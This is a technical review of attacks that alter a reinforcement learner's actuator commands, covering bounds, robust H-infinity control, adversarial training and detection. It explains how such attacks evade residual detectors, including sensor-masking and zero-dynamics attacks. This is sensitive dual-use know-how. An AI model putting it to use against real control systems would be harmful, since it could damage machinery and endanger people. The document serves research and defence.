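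Liu and Lai tested the attack on a ring of ten positions, where the learner could stay or move one or two places either way. Each command took effect with probability between 0.5 and 1; otherwise the learner landed at random on one of the five nearest positions. Three efficient learning algorithms each trained for a billion episodes of ten steps. The attacker's cost and loss grew logarithmically, and LCB-H nearly matched an attack with full knowledge of the plant.

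The general bound does not explain this success. Mean rewards in the experiment ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and at the last step the gap is a difference between two mean rewards, so $\Delta$ was at most 0.6. The second term of the bound therefore exceeds 12 billion, more than the experiment's 10 billion steps. The evidence that the attack needs few altered commands at this scale comes from the simulation, because the theorem establishes only how that number grows in the long run.

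### Continuous commands

With continuous commands, the attacker can't try every command to find the worst. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack called LCBT, which divides the range of commands into a tree of smaller and smaller regions. The attacker starts with two halves, tests one command from each, and splits a region further once its width becomes the main source of uncertainty about its value. The search concentrates on regions that look bad. The attacker also accepts any command within a chosen distance of the target, since a learner will almost never match a continuous target exactly.

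The cost grows at most as

$$R + M H^3\, T^E \log(MTH)$$

where $M$ is the number of regions into which the attacker divides the states, and $E$ is less than 1. With the paper's settings, $E$ is 1/3 for a slider on a rail and 1/2 for a vehicle on a plane. The table shows how often the finished policies chose a command within the accepted distance of the target, after 400,000 training steps for the slider and 800,000 for the vehicle.

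| Task | Learning algorithm | Black-box attack | Attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Slider | PPO | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Vehicle | DDPG | 70.7% | 77.5% |
| Vehicle | TD3 | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The accepted commands covered at most about 6% of the slider's range, so these matches are far above chance. DDPG on the vehicle was the exception. More training did not help, as its match under the black-box attack had been 72.7% after 700,000 steps. TD3 also required fewer altered commands than DDPG, which the paper attributes to TD3's ability to cope with a changing environment.

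As with LCB-H, the experiments are more persuasive than the bound. With all its constants included, the bound for the slider exceeds 20 million altered commands if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes, but the experiment that counted altered commands lasted 300,000 steps.

### When altering commands is not enough

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attack on commands alone must fail, assuming the attacker leaves the learner alone whenever it does what the attacker wants. A machine has two states, here called cold and warm, and two commands, stay and switch. Staying earns 0.25 when cold and 0.6 when warm, and switching earns 1 in either state. Each episode has two steps, and the attacker wants the machine always to stay.

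A learner that starts in the cold state and stays twice earns 0.5, while one that switches and then stays earns 1.6. If the attacker turns the switch into a stay, the learner earns 0.25 twice, which is also 0.5. The attacker can at best create a tie, which gives the learner no reason to prefer staying. This agrees with Liu and Lai's condition, because staying is the worst command in the cold state and $\Delta$ is zero.

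Falsifying only the rewards also fails if they must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker can report a reward of 0 for the switch, but the learner still reaches the warm state and earns 0.6 there, more than the 0.5 from staying cold.

An attacker who can alter both commands and rewards succeeds. They turn the switch into a stay and report a reward of 0, so the learner receives 0 and then 0.25, half of what it gets by staying twice. Rangi and colleagues prove that this method works against any learner whose regret without an attack grows as $\sqrt T$. The number of altered steps also grows as $\sqrt T$, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the plant. If the attacker can report rewards of any size, falsifying rewards is enough.

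Combining the two attacks requires more access. On a conveyor belt whose reward depends on measured speed, the attacker would have to falsify the motor's command and also either the speed measurement or the reward calculation.

### Allowing for swapped commands

Liu and Lai's 2020 paper also contains a defence, published a year before the review that described actuator defences as missing. Their learner, MOUCB, must be given a limit $B$ on the number of swaps. If it has chosen an option $n$ times, $B$ swaps can shift that option's average by at most $B/n$ times the difference between the best and worst options. MOUCB estimates this difference and adds the possible error to the usual UCB bonus, so it doesn't rule out an option that an attacker may have made look bad.

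In the motor example, suppose the learner has chosen high 1,000 times and $B$ is 100. Swaps can lower the average reward for high only from 1 to 0.9, which is still well above the average for medium. MOUCB's regret grows in proportion to $\log T$ or $B$, whichever is larger.

In a simulation with ten options, Liu and Lai limited the attacker to 2,000 swaps and prepared the learner for $B = 3{,}000$. MOUCB did almost as well under attack as ordinary UCB did without one, even when the attacker knew the options' true values. But MOUCB begins by choosing every option $2B$ times, which took 60,000 rounds and would take just as long if nobody attacked. Its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker makes more than $B$ swaps, and the method doesn't handle changing states. In 2021, Liu and Lai left a defence for sequential problems to future work.

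### Learning from corrupted episodes

Corruption-robust learning, which tolerates some false rewards and transitions, does cover sequences of commands. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for an attacker who sees each command before deciding whether to interfere. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret grows as

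$$\sqrt{T} + C^2$$

where $C$ is the total corruption. The paper adds up the attacker's changes to mean rewards and transition probabilities over all steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a swapped command adds at most 3 to $C$. The reward can change by 1, and the transition can contribute 2, because one next state's probability may fall from 1 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1.

The algorithm estimates the return of every candidate policy and permanently discards those that look clearly worse than the best. Its margin for error is wide enough that corruption cannot make it discard the best policy while $C$ stays below about $\sqrt{HT}$. Rangi and colleagues attribute this bound to BARBAR-RL, Chen's other algorithm, which assumes an attacker who commits before seeing the learner's policy. In the earlier bound by Lykouris and colleagues, $C$ also multiplied $\sqrt T$, so even light corruption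 loosened the bound considerably.

Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and the learner can lose at most 1 in each. With $C = 10$, the simplified bound is $100 + 100 = 200$. With $C = 100$, it is 10,100, which is uninformative because the learner can lose at most 10,000 in total. An attacker could reach $C = 100$ with 34 swaps of the most disruptive kind, about one every 300 episodes. In general, the bound becomes uninformative once $C$ is about $\sqrt T$.

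No algorithm could raise this limit much without learning more slowly when there is no attack. If a learner's regret grows as $\sqrt T$ without an attack, Rangi's attacker can impose a target policy by altering only about $\sqrt T$ steps. The learner then loses reward in nearly every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The seemingly more favourable $\sqrt T + C$ bound of Wei and colleagues can't apply to this attacker if $C$ counts only the steps the attacker actually alters, because about $\sqrt T$ alterations would then leave the regret near $\sqrt T$, which contradicts Rangi's result. If the attacker instead fixes a rule before each episode, such as "run low whenever the learner chooses high", Chen's definition takes the largest change over all commands, so the rule adds to $C$ even in episodes where the learner never chooses high. $C$ then grows in proportion to $T$, and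 the bound again gives no useful guarantee.

Chen's algorithm is also far from practical. For a small belt with 10 states, 11 commands and 10 steps per episode, the full bound is uninformative until after about 13 billion episodes, even with no attack. The algorithm would have to compare up to $11^{100}$ policies. Chen and colleagues list an efficient version as an open problem.

### Recording what the motor did

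Liu and Lai attribute the success of their attack to an "information gap" in which only the attacker knows which option produced each reward. A tamper-proof meter on the motor could close this gap.

Correct records alone may not improve the learner's rewards, however. Suppose a UCB learner credits each reward to the setting that actually ran, and the attacker replaces every choice of high with low. The learner never collects data on high, so its uncertainty bonus keeps making it choose high. It earns about 0 per round, whereas the deceived learner earned 0.5 on medium. The attacker has to make a swap in every round, instead of 124 swaps in a million rounds, but the learner is worse off while the attack lasts.

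The learner should record both the command it sent and the command the motor executed. It can then discover that "high" is currently executed as "low", choose "medium" for now, and test "high" again later. If training can wait, it is simpler to stop as soon as the two records differ.

The meter can reveal an attack by checking a random sample of rounds. If the attacker can't predict which rounds the meter will check, checking 1% of them would miss all 124 swaps 29% of the time, while checking 5% would miss all of them less than 0.2% of the time. Spot checks would not repair the unchecked records, though, so the designer might have to discard the training run.

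Liu and Lai did not test a log of executed commands or estimate its cost. Such a log would need a meter on each actuator, with a protected connection and a clock for matching readings to commands. The meter would also have to be accurate enough to tell commands apart. If the possible commands are 0.1 apart, an error of more than 0.05 can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong one.

Some learning algorithms would also need changes. Unlike Q-learning, PPO relies on commands drawn from its own recent policy. PPO could discard the altered steps, but then an attacker could prevent it from ever learning about a good command by altering every attempt at that command.

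### Defences since 2023

Few recent defences address this attack. In 2024, *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* named only two papers on defences against altered commands, one by Tessler's group and one by Tan's. Neither covers a real attacker who corrupts the training.

Short overviews in two 2026 papers suggest that little has changed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes attacks that alter commands, including attacks on groups of agents that learn together, but lists no defences alongside them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites three defences for reinforcement learning, including Tessler's; the latest of the three dates from 2023. Both papers are mainly about learning from human preferences, so their overviews may have missed work in control engineering.

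*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more recent, but it protects learning from stored data. It certifies how much poisoning a learner can tolerate, and in tests on HalfCheetah the defended policies performed well above the guaranteed minimum. Its "action-level" certificates might help a designer whose recordings contain a few steps with swapped commands, but they don't cover live commands that an attacker swaps on their way to a motor while the agent is learning.

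## The linear-quadratic game shared by control theory and reinforcement learning

Control engineers designed for the worst possible disturbance before reinforcement learning researchers did, and both fields use the same zero-sum game. In control theory, the game is part of H-infinity control, which limits how strongly the worst disturbance can affect a plant. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) bases its training method on H-infinity control. When the plant is linear and the cost is a sum of squares, the game has an exact solution, which shows how much protection feedback gives against an attacker who adds to commands and where that protection ends.

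### Training against an opponent that pushes

Pinto and colleagues wanted policies trained in a simulator to work on real robots. They reasoned that an error in the simulator, such as too little friction, has the same effect as an extra force on the robot. They therefore trained the policy against an adversary, a second network that applies forces to the simulated robot. The policy and the adversary play a zero-sum game and train in turns, each improving while the other is frozen.

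The group tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies on each from different random starts. Pole balancing was too easy to show a difference between the methods. On the other four tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average score than ordinary training when nothing interfered with the policies. The best policies from each method differed less. Adversarial training's best policy scored 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but 3,590 against 3,614 on Hopper. Adversarial training also helped when the group changed a robot's mass or friction, or trained a new adversary against the finished policy.

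These forces act on the body directly rather than by altering the policy's commands. On Hopper, for example, the adversary pushed on the foot. Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the same controls as the policy, but preferred to give it powers that the policy lacks.

The H-infinity game covers both cases. Control engineers write $x$ for the state, $u$ for the command and $w$ for the disturbance, and a linear plant follows

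$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed matrices. If $C = B$, the plant receives $B(u_t + w_t)$, so $w_t$ is exactly what an attacker adds to the command. A push on the foot has a different $C$, and the motors may be unable to cancel it directly.

Pinto's adversary can apply any force up to a maximum without penalty, whereas the H-infinity game sets no maximum but penalizes the adversary for any force it applies.

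### The game on a single motor

Suppose a motor moves a slider along a rail. The state $x$ is the slider's distance from its target, $u$ is the move that the controller commands, and $w$ is the extra move that an attacker adds:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The controller tries to minimise the following sum and the attacker tries to maximise it:

$$\sum_t \big(x_t^2 + u_t^2 - g^2 w_t^2\big)$$

The game penalizes the controller for distance from the target and for effort. It penalizes the attacker by $g^2$ for each unit of $w^2$, so a high $g^2$ means a weak attacker.

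In a game of this kind the value of a state has the form $Px^2$, and the whole problem reduces to finding the number $P$. The value now must equal the cost of this step plus the value of the next state:

$$P x^2 = \min_u \max_w \big[\,x^2 + u^2 - g^2 w^2 + P(x+u+w)^2\,\big]$$

The attacker's best push follows from setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{P}{g^2 - P}\,(x+u)$$

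This is a maximum only if $P < g^2$. If $P$ is larger than $g^2$, the damage from a bigger push grows faster than its price, and the attacker gains without limit. Putting the best push back into the equation leaves

$$P x^2 = \min_u \Big[\,x^2 + u^2 + \frac{g^2 P}{g^2 - P}(x+u)^2\Big]$$

The best command is $u = -Kx$, where the gain $K$ sets how strongly the controller corrects an error:

$$K = \frac{P}{1 + (1 - 1/g^2)P}, \qquad P = 1 + \frac{P}{1 + (1 - 1/g^2)P}$$

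The gain is therefore $P - 1$. Multiplying out gives the quadratic $P^2 - P = g^2/(g^2-1)$, whose positive root is the solution.

The table compares three controllers. The fourth column shows the total cost of correcting an initial error of 1 when nobody attacks. The last column shows the highest cost an attacker can cause per unit of attack energy (the sum of all the $w^2$) when the slider starts on target.

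| Price $g^2$ | $P$ | Gain $K$ | Cost without attack | Worst cost per unit of attack energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Planning for an attacker makes the controller correct errors more strongly. At $g^2 = 4$ this raises the cost without an attack by about 3% and lowers the worst-case cost by about a quarter. At $g^2 = 2$ the cost without an attack is 24% higher than under the ordinary controller. If the attacker adds 0.2 to every command, the slider settles 0.32 from its target under the ordinary controller, 0.26 at $g^2 = 4$ and 0.20 at $g^2 = 2$. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this tradeoff for plants that face both random noise and a deliberate disturbance. Ordinary linear-quadratic control is the special case with only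 the noise, and H-infinity control is the one with only the disturbance.

The equation for $P$ also supplies the guarantee. The attacker's actual push can never do better than the best one, so at every step

$$P x_{t+1}^2 - P x_t^2 \le g^2 w_t^2 - x_t^2 - u_t^2$$

Adding up all the steps gives

$$\sum_t \big(x_t^2 + u_t^2\big) \le P x_0^2 + g^2 \sum_t w_t^2$$

This holds for every attack, even if the attacker reads each command before choosing $w$. As long as $P < g^2$, the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't affect the value, so the attacker gains nothing by reading the command. In the blending model of action-robust training, by contrast, an attacker who reads the command can defeat a random policy.

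### Why the guarantee stops at $g^2 = 2$

At $g^2 = 2$ the solution is $P = g^2 = 2$, and for smaller $g^2$ no solution exists. An attacker who cancels every correction by setting $w = Kx$ shows why. The slider stays where it is, and at each step, per unit of $x^2$, the controller's penalty is $1 + K^2$ and the attacker's is $g^2K^2$. For the ordinary gain of 0.618, these are 1.38 and $0.38g^2$, so the controller's penalty exceeds the attacker's at every step, forever, if $g^2$ is below 3.62.

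With a stronger gain, the attacker must push harder to cancel the controller's corrections. At $K = 1$ the controller's penalty is 2 and the attacker's is $g^2$, so they break even at $g^2 = 2$. Above $K = 1$ the slider overshoots, and the attacker can use a smaller push to keep it swinging from side to side. At $K = 1.2$, a push of $0.8x$ in the direction of the overshoot is enough, and the attacker gains from it whenever $g^2$ is below 3.81. No other gain withstands attacks at a lower $g^2$ than $K = 1$ does.

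If the motor stays still without a signal, cancelling every correction has the same effect as blocking every command. At $g^2 = 4$, a gain of 0.758 makes this attack unprofitable within the game, but the slider never reaches its target. The guarantee holds only because the attack energy grows forever, and the permitted cost grows with it. H-infinity control limits damage in proportion to the energy of the attack signal, but a larger signal is no harder to produce for someone who has taken over the motor drive.

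The controller does recover if each push $w$ stays below a fixed fraction of the error $x$. For gains $K$ up to 1, the error shrinks whenever $|w| < K|x|$. A motor that delivers 30% less than commanded has $w = 0.3Kx$, well inside this limit, so the slider recovers without any training on weakened motors, unlike the offline policies that Ayabe and colleagues tested.

### When the players train in turns

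A designer who knows the plant can simply solve for $P$. A learning agent has to find the gain by trial and error, and Pinto's alternation can fail even on a linear plant. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a plant with one state:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t$$

Without control, the error $x$ grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The attacker's input $w$ enters in the same place as the command $u$, has a third of its effect, and carries a penalty of $2.0736\,w^2$. The controller's best policy in this game is $u = 5.50x$.

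Suppose training starts from $u = 4.6x$, which shrinks the error to 63% of its size at each step without an adversary. The adversary then learns a policy of the form $w = -\ell x$. The plant becomes unstable once $\ell$ reaches about 2.47. At that point, the adversary's penalty is 12.6 per unit of $x^2$ and the agent's cost is 22.2, so the adversary still gains by increasing $\ell$. In the experiment, the adversary's updates entered the unstable region even with extremely small steps. The cost of an unstable plant is infinite, so learning cannot continue.

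Training can still fail from a better starting policy. When the agent starts with $u = 6.6x$, the adversary finds a best reply, $w = 2.56x$, and the plant remains stable. The failure occurs when the adversary is then frozen and the agent trains. The cost function subtracts a penalty for the adversary's action, now fixed at 13.6 per unit of $x^2$. It adds only 1 per unit of $x^2$ for the error, plus a penalty for the agent's command. The agent can therefore exploit this particular adversary by letting the error grow, which lowers the total cost, and its policy drifts until the plant becomes unstable.

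Both failures depend partly on details that Pinto's version lacks. Pinto's adversary has a maximum force and no penalty for using it, and a simulated episode ends after a limited time, so the total reward stays finite. Even so, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports related problems. On plants that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and it can make the trained policy less robust. The paper's remedy uses a dissipation inequality, a condition of the same kind as the step-by-step inequality for the slider, which prevents a measure of stored error from rising by more than the disturbance supplies.

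Zhang, Hu and Başar's own remedy requires the starting policy to satisfy a robust stability condition, meaning that it stabilises the plant and leaves the worst adversary with a finite gain. For the slider with a gain of up to 1, this condition is $1 + 1/K^2 < g^2$. In their example, the worst ratio of the agent's cost to the adversary's payment is 1.76 for $u = 4.6x$ and 0.91 for $u = 6.6x$. The ratio must be below 1, so only the second policy satisfies the condition.

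The other part is the order of training. After each update of the agent, the adversary trains until it has found its best reply to the new policy, so the agent can never exploit an outdated opponent. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the agent starts from a robustly stable policy and takes small enough steps, every later policy is also robustly stable, and the policies converge to the best one. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of updates.

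To find a suitable start, they adjust the gain in small steps that reduce the H-infinity norm, the square root of the worst-case ratio. This turned $u = 4.6x$ into a suitable start, from which even simple alternation, with one update for each player, converged quickly. Updating both players at once also usually worked from a robustly stable start, though this has not been proved. Some schedules with several adversary updates for each agent update still failed.

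### Control theory's own learning methods

Control engineers also developed methods, called adaptive dynamic programming, that learn a controller from measurements. The controller estimates the value function while the plant runs and derives its commands from the estimate. Integral reinforcement learning is a version for continuous-time plants. It uses the fact that, over a short interval, the value falls by exactly the cost accumulated in that interval.

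The slider example shows how this replaces a model. With $K = 0.618$ and no attack, an error of 1 becomes 0.382 after one step, and that step costs 1.382. So $P - 0.382^2P = 1.382$, which gives $P = 1.618$. The learner finds this correct value without a model of how the slider responds to commands. If an attacker secretly adds 0.2, the error after the step is 0.582 and the same calculation gives 2.09 instead, so a learner of this kind needs some way to account for the attack.

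Two papers from 2015, one by Modares, Lewis and Jiang and the other by Luo, Wu and Huang, used such learning for H-infinity control. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, build on this line of work and apply it explicitly to actuator attacks. Their plant is

$$\dot x = f(x) + G(x)(u + a) + d$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $a$ is the attacker's addition to the command and $d$ is an ordinary disturbance. Control engineers call this attack false data injection. The controller pays for error and effort, and both $a$ and $d$ have a price, as in the slider's game.

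The learner writes the value function $V$ as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and adjusts the weights to satisfy

$$V(x(t)) - V(x(t-\Delta T)) + \int_{t-\Delta T}^{t} \text{cost}\; d\tau = 0$$

over short intervals $\Delta T$. The unknown $f$ does not appear. The learner also replays stored intervals, so that it keeps learning after the plant has settled and new measurements carry little information. The command is

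$$u = -\lambda \tanh\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\lambda} R^{-1} G(x)^\top \nabla V(x)\Big)$$

where $R$ sets the price of effort. The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so no command can exceed the motor's limit $\lambda$.

The cost in the integral includes the worst attack according to the current estimate of $V$, because the learner cannot observe the real one. But the measured states reflect the real attack. Vu and Doan treat the mismatch as a bounded error in the learning.

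### Recovery within a fixed time

Vu and Doan's main theorem concerns a number $J$ that combines the plant's error with the error in the learned weights. They show that

$$\dot J \le -c_1 J^{\rho} - c_2 J^{\theta} + \Delta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1 < \theta$$

The term with $\theta$ shrinks large errors quickly, and the term with $\rho$ removes small errors in a finite time. If $\Delta$ were zero, $J$ would reach zero within

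$$\frac{1}{c_1(1-\rho)} + \frac{1}{c_2(\theta-1)}$$

With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, this is 3 seconds, however large the initial error. Attacks, disturbances and approximation errors make $\Delta$ positive, so $J$ reaches only a neighbourhood of zero. The attack's contribution to $\Delta$ grows with the square of the attack's size.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

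- The designer knows $G$, the effect of commands on the plant. Only $f$ is unknown.
- The state stays within a known region throughout. The theorem assumes this and does not prove it.
- The attack and the disturbance have a limited size and finite total energy. An attack that never ends would usually break the energy condition, although the convergence proof uses only the limit on size.
- The attacker adds $a$ after the controller has limited its command, and the motor can execute the sum. If the motor itself saturates, Vu and Doan say that the game would generally need a new formulation.
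- The learner can approximate the value function closely, and the stored data vary enough to determine all the weights.

If a motor is stuck at a fixed setting, $a$ equals that setting minus the command. This signal is bounded, so it can meet the limit on size, but the resulting neighbourhood may be larger than the region in which the theorem applies.

The test used a simulated robot arm with two joints and a command limit of 8. An attack lasted from 4 to 10 seconds and reached 0.95 at one joint and 0.75 at the other, so it never exceeded 12% of the limit. A smaller disturbance continued throughout. The arm returned to its target position, and the commands stayed within the limit.

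Vu and Doan then started the arm from five distances, the largest five times the smallest. It reached the target region after 1.30, 2.58, 2.80, 3.96 and 4.16 seconds. The attack began at 4 seconds, after the arm had already reached the region in four of the five runs, so those runs provide little evidence about recovery under attack. The arm was also easy to control in one respect, because in the paper's equations gravity pulls it back to the target position, where it would eventually settle without any control. Vu and Doan did not compare their controller with another.

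The initial weights had a much greater effect. Vu and Doan normally choose them using a linear model fitted to earlier recordings, which gives a stabilising policy from the start. With deliberately bad weights, the time to reach the target region rose from 2.58 seconds to as much as 57.84 seconds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a time bound can be long even if it doesn't depend on the starting point. But a plant under attack may need to recover faster, so a good starting policy matters a great deal in practice, as it does in Zhang, Hu and Başar's work.

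### Different standards, some shared conferences

| | Assumptions about the plant | What the work proves | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | A simulator is available | No guarantee of stability or convergence | Five simulated tasks, 50 policies on each |
| Zhang, Hu and Başar | Linear, with exact gradients | Convergence, with a stable plant throughout training | Small linear plants in simulation |
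| Vu and Doan | Nonlinear, with a known response to commands | Recovery to a neighbourhood within a fixed time | One simulated arm |

None of the three tested a real machine. Reinforcement learning researchers mainly ask whether a method works across many tasks and random starts, while control researchers mainly ask whether the plant stays stable. Pang and Jiang (2020) take the control approach in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, tolerates small errors in every round when the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic.

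NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, published Zhang, Hu and Başar's paper, though its four reviewers raised different concerns (NeurIPS reviews, 2020). One called it a great paper but asked whether classical robust control could solve the problem directly, given that the matrices seemed to be known, and pointed to earlier work on adaptive dynamic programming by Frank Lewis and others. Another thought the theory sound but largely standard, and doubted that it was novel enough for the conference. A third wrote that the linear-quadratic regulator, the version of the problem without an adversary, is almost never used in practice. A fourth considered the linear case too limited. Four reviews are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers in one field can find work between the two too familiar while those in the other find it too narrow.

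The two communities nevertheless have much in common. All three works in the table cite the same book on H-infinity control, by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, NeurIPS 2019) claimed the first proof that policy optimisation solves this game. A follow-up, *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at MIT and the University of Illinois, NeurIPS 2021), uses the same game for risk-sensitive control, in which the controller gives extra weight to rare, very bad outcomes. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, published at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, also uses this equivalence between risk-sensitive control and the game.

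Learning for Dynamics and Control, a conference devoted to the overlap between control theory and reinforcement learning, has published work on both attacks and robust design. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (2022) studies false costs on the same kind of plant. It cites a paper from that conference on data poisoning, a NeurIPS paper on policy poisoning, and an American Control Conference paper on attacks against groups of learning agents.

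Control theory and reinforcement learning share less of their work on actuator attacks. Vu and Doan's 36 references include neither Pinto's paper nor the action-robust training of Tessler and colleagues. Vocabulary is an obstacle here too, because the H-infinity literature calls the attacker a disturbance. Control theory had a defence against attacks that add to commands long before the 2021 review reported that such defences were missing.

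### Neural policies and motors with limits

Much of the theory depends on the value function having the form $Px^2$. In the linear-quadratic game, every policy pair at which both gradients are zero is a solution, so an agent that stops improving has found the best policy. Neural policies lack this guarantee. They also lack an equivalent of the short formula for the worst-case ratio, so the designer cannot easily check whether a network is robustly stable before training begins. Zhang, Hu and Başar list the extension to nonlinear plants as future work.

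A linear model can still describe a nonlinear plant near its operating point. Zhang, Hu and Başar note that $w$ may stand for the model's error as well as for an attack, because the guarantee covers disturbances that depend nonlinearly on the state. On the slider with $K = 0.758$, the error $|x|$ still shrinks if the attack and the model's error together stay below $0.758|x|$. A larger model error therefore reduces the size of the attack that the controller can tolerate, and the model usually becomes less accurate as the plant moves away from its operating point.

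Motor limits cause a more serious failure. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's example, the best policy always sends a command 5.5 times the error. If the motor cannot execute a command larger than 1, its strongest correction changes the state by 0.45 in one step, while an error of $x$ grows by $1.7x$. Once the error exceeds 0.26, it keeps growing whatever the command. If an attacker can also add up to 1 at every step, this threshold falls to 0.18. A robust gain helps below the threshold, but above it no policy can keep control of the plant without a stronger motor or a second actuator.

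## Detecting altered commands with watermarks and value functions

A robust controller can tolerate an attack that stays within its design limits. An attack that exceeds them must be detected before the plant drifts too far to recover. Control engineers usually detect attacks by comparing the plant's behaviour with a model's predictions. Many learned controllers have no model of the plant, but they often have a value function, which a 2026 method uses to look for attacks.

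### Residual tests

Take the slider on its rail again, now with random noise. The controller sends the command $u_t$, the attacker adds $\delta_t$, and the noise adds $n_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + \delta_t + n_t$$

A detector that knows the position and the command predicts that the next reading will be $x_t + u_t$. The residual is the next reading minus this prediction, $r_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - x_t - u_t$. If no one has tampered with the sensor, the residual equals $\delta_t + n_t$.

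Suppose the noise has variance 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the attacker adds 0.2 at every step. A single residual of 0.2 is well within the noise. But the average of 57 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.066, and 0.2 is three times as large. If the alarm sounds whenever this average is more than three standard deviations from zero, each window of 57 steps has an even chance of catching the attack, and five windows in a row miss it about 3% of the time. False alarms occur about once every 21,000 steps.

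*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) uses a chi-squared detector in its simulations. The detector adds up the squares of recent residuals, each divided by its normal variance. On the slider, each term averages 1 in normal operation and 1.16 under this attack. The detector takes longer than the plain average to detect a steady push, but it also responds to an attacker who alternates between adding and subtracting 0.2, which leaves the average at zero.

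So an error added to the commands is often easy to detect if the sensor readings are correct and the model is accurate. A poor model makes attacks harder to identify, because an unexpected load that shifts the slider by 0.2 per step produces the same residual as the attack.

An attacker who also controls the sensors can defeat the test. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) describes an attacker who simulates the effect of what they add to the commands and subtracts it from every reading. The readings then have the same statistics as in normal operation. If the attacker adds 0.2 at every step, the slider is 10 units off after 50 steps while the sensor still reports it near its target.

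### A hidden attack with honest sensors

Some attacks on commands escape detection without any false readings. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, from some other starting state. Take a linear plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B\delta_t$ with honest sensors that report $Cx_t$. (The ordinary commands drop out, because the detector knows them and can subtract their effect.) An undetectable attack exists if and only if some number $s$, some vector $g$ and some nonzero state $x$ satisfy

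$$s\,x = Ax + Bg, \qquad Cx = 0$$

The first equation lets the attacker keep the state pointing in the direction $x$ while its size changes by a factor of $s$ at each step. The second makes that direction invisible to the sensors. If $s$ is greater than 1, the invisible part of the state grows. Control engineers call this a zero-dynamics attack.

An invented plant has two quantities, of which a sensor measures only $x_1$. The other, $x_2$, might be the strain in a drive shaft.

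$$x_1 \leftarrow x_2 + \delta, \qquad x_2 \leftarrow 0.5\,x_2 - 0.7\,\delta$$

Without an attack, $x_2$ halves at every step. An attacker who always sends $\delta = -x_2$ holds $x_1$ at zero, and $x_2$ becomes $0.5x_2 + 0.7x_2 = 1.2x_2$, growing by 20% per step. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 0.4 after 20 steps, 15 after 40 and about 91 after 50. Feedback does not help, because the controller measures $x_1 = 0$ and has nothing to correct.

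The attacker doesn't need to measure $x_2$ either. If the plant starts at rest and the attacker sends −0.01, −0.012, −0.0144 and so on, $x_1$ moves to −0.01 at the first step and then halves its distance from zero at each later step. Weerakkody and colleagues prove that the trace in the residual always fades in this way for a standard detector. A defender who knows the starting state could in principle detect the trace, as *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) explains, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would hide it.

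The simplest remedy is to measure $x_2$. The condition $Cx = 0$ then has no nonzero solution, and a sensor with that much noise would give a reading three standard deviations from normal by step 28. A second sensor on $x_1$ would not help. For a learned controller, any quantity that the designer leaves out of the observations is hidden from both the policy and any detector that uses the same observations.

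The attack also needs ever larger changes to the commands. If the attacker can shift a command by at most 1, $x_2$ levels off at 1.4 and $x_1$ moves to 0.4, even if the controller does nothing. This limit protects the plant only because the plant is stable without control.

### Changing the plant

The attacker who sends −0.01, −0.012 and so on relies on an exact model. If the defender changes the coefficient −0.7 to −0.6, the attacker's sequence no longer cancels $x_2$, and the leftover error in $x_1$ grows by 20% per step. That error reaches three standard deviations of the noise at step 40, when $x_2$ is already about 13. A change to −0.4 exposes the attack at step 34, when $x_2$ is about 3.

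An attacker who can measure $x_2$ and sends $\delta = -x_2$ stays hidden after either change, but with −0.4 the hidden strain shrinks by 10% per step, so the attack does no harm.

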